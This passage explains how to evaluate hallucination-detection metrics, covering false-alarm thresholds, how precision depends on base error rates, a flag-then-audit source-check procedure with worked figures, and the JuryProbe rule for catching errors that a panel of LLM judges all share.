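The best metric can also depend on the false-alarm rate allowed. Pawar and colleagues tested false-alarm limits from 1% to 15%. On AmbigQA's ambiguous questions, their TopK score caught the most errors at limits of 1% to 3%, while CoCoA did best at higher limits. Raising the limit from 5% to 15% caught many more errors on finance questions and handwritten cheques, but made little difference on financial summaries. AUROC doesn't show these differences because it averages over all thresholds.

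A threshold that works for one set of questions can be nearly useless for another. If $\pi$ is the share of answers that are wrong, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

If a metric flags 50% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, its precision is 93% when 74% of answers are wrong, as in Cherif's results for Natural Questions. Its precision is only 11% when 2.5% of answers are wrong, as on ARC-Challenge.

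The user should repeat the whole test when the model, prompt, comparator or subject matter changes. For example, on financial summaries, Pawar and colleagues' graded similarity score worked well for GPT-5.4 but was no better than guessing for GPT-4.1 mini. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that detectors based on models' internal states performed close to random on data unlike their training data.

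### Using both kinds of metric together

When finding sources takes a lot of work, a pairwise metric can help you decide which answers to check first. Suppose 200 of a system's 1,000 answers are wrong, and the metric flags 100 of the wrong answers and 80 of the right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 720 | 820 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

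Precision is 100/180, or 56%, and recall is 100/200, or 50%. The procedure then has two more steps:

1. Check all 180 flagged answers against a source.
2. Draw 82 of the 820 unflagged answers at random and check those against a source too.

The first step removes most of the false alarms. If the source check correctly classifies 90% of both right and wrong answers, it rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers flagged by the pairwise metric and 8 of the right ones, so precision rises to 92%. Recall falls slightly, to 45%, because the source check accepts the other 10 wrong answers.

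The second step, the audit, gives a rough estimate of how many errors the metric missed. About 12% of the 820 unflagged answers are wrong, so a careful audit of 82 of them should find about 10 errors, which implies about 100 missed errors in total. Because of chance, the count will vary. About 95% of such audits would find between 5 and 15 errors, which implies 50 to 150 misses and a recall of 67% to 40%. Even so, without the audit the user might assume that all the unflagged answers were correct.

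This procedure takes 262 source checks instead of 1,000. But with ten samples per answer, it also takes 10,000 extra generations, so it saves money only if a source check costs more than about 14 generations. That is likely if a person has to search for evidence. If every answer comes with a document, automatically checking each answer against its document is usually cheaper and catches more errors.

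### JuryProbe and the claims that judges accept

An audit that finds many errors is a reason to check the accepted answers too. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) turns this idea into a rule for panels of language models that judge claims without a source. Checking only disputed claims can't catch mistakes that all the judges share.

JuryProbe first runs the panel on false claims with known labels and measures two things. One is the average correlation between the judges' wrong acceptances. The other is the "lift", which compares how often all the judges accept a false claim with how often they would if their errors were independent. If $q$ is the observed rate and $p_j$ is the rate at which judge $j$ accepts false claims, then for three judges

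$$\text{lift} = \frac{q}{p_1 p_2 p_3}$$

The rule treats the panel as high-risk if the correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5 and the excess is statistically significant. In that case, the same judges re-examine every claim the majority accepted, this time with a trusted source. Otherwise the majority verdict stands.

Zhou and Lin tested three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters as judges of claims from FEVER. They made half of the claims false, for example by changing a date. For changed numbers, the correlation was 0.40. All three judges accepted 15.9% of the false claims that GPT-4o could detect, about three times the rate expected if their errors were independent. The next table gives results on new claims, averaged over ten random splits with 150 true and 150 false claims each.

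| Which claims get a source check | False claims accepted | True claims accepted | Verdicts with a source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7% | 58.1% | 0 |
| Those on which the judges disagree | 20.1% | 76.2% | 420 |
| Those that the majority accepts (JuryProbe) | 0% | 58.1% | 454 |
| All | 0% | 100% | 900 |

JuryProbe removed all the wrong acceptances using half as many source-based verdicts as checking every claim would require. But it never re-examined rejected claims, so it still rejected 42% of true claims. It suits a user who would much rather lose a true claim than publish a false one.

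The source check accounts for this improvement. Checking every accepted claim without measuring risk would have given identical results, because the rule classed the panel as high-risk in all ten splits. Measuring risk saves work only when the risk is low. On claims that contradicted themselves, the rule never required source checks, which avoided looking up sources for about 28% of the claims, but wrong acceptances were 1.3% instead of 0.9%. Zhou and Lin haven't shown that the rule can reliably identify a safe panel on naturally occurring claims.

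The perfect result also depends on ideal sources. Each false FEVER claim differed from its source by a small edit, which made the contradiction easy to find. On scientific claims checked against passages from a simple keyword search, JuryProbe reduced wrong acceptances from 21% to about 2%, but the share of true claims accepted fell from 60% to around 30%.

The risk estimate goes out of date when the kind of false claim changes. Zhou and Lin calibrated the panel on self-contradictory claims, then replaced all the false claims with ones containing changed numbers. Without recalibration, the panel accepted 43% of them. A new labeled set of 95 false claims revealed the risk in all ten splits. For claims with changed names, 95 labels also revealed it in all ten, but 25 labels revealed it in only three.
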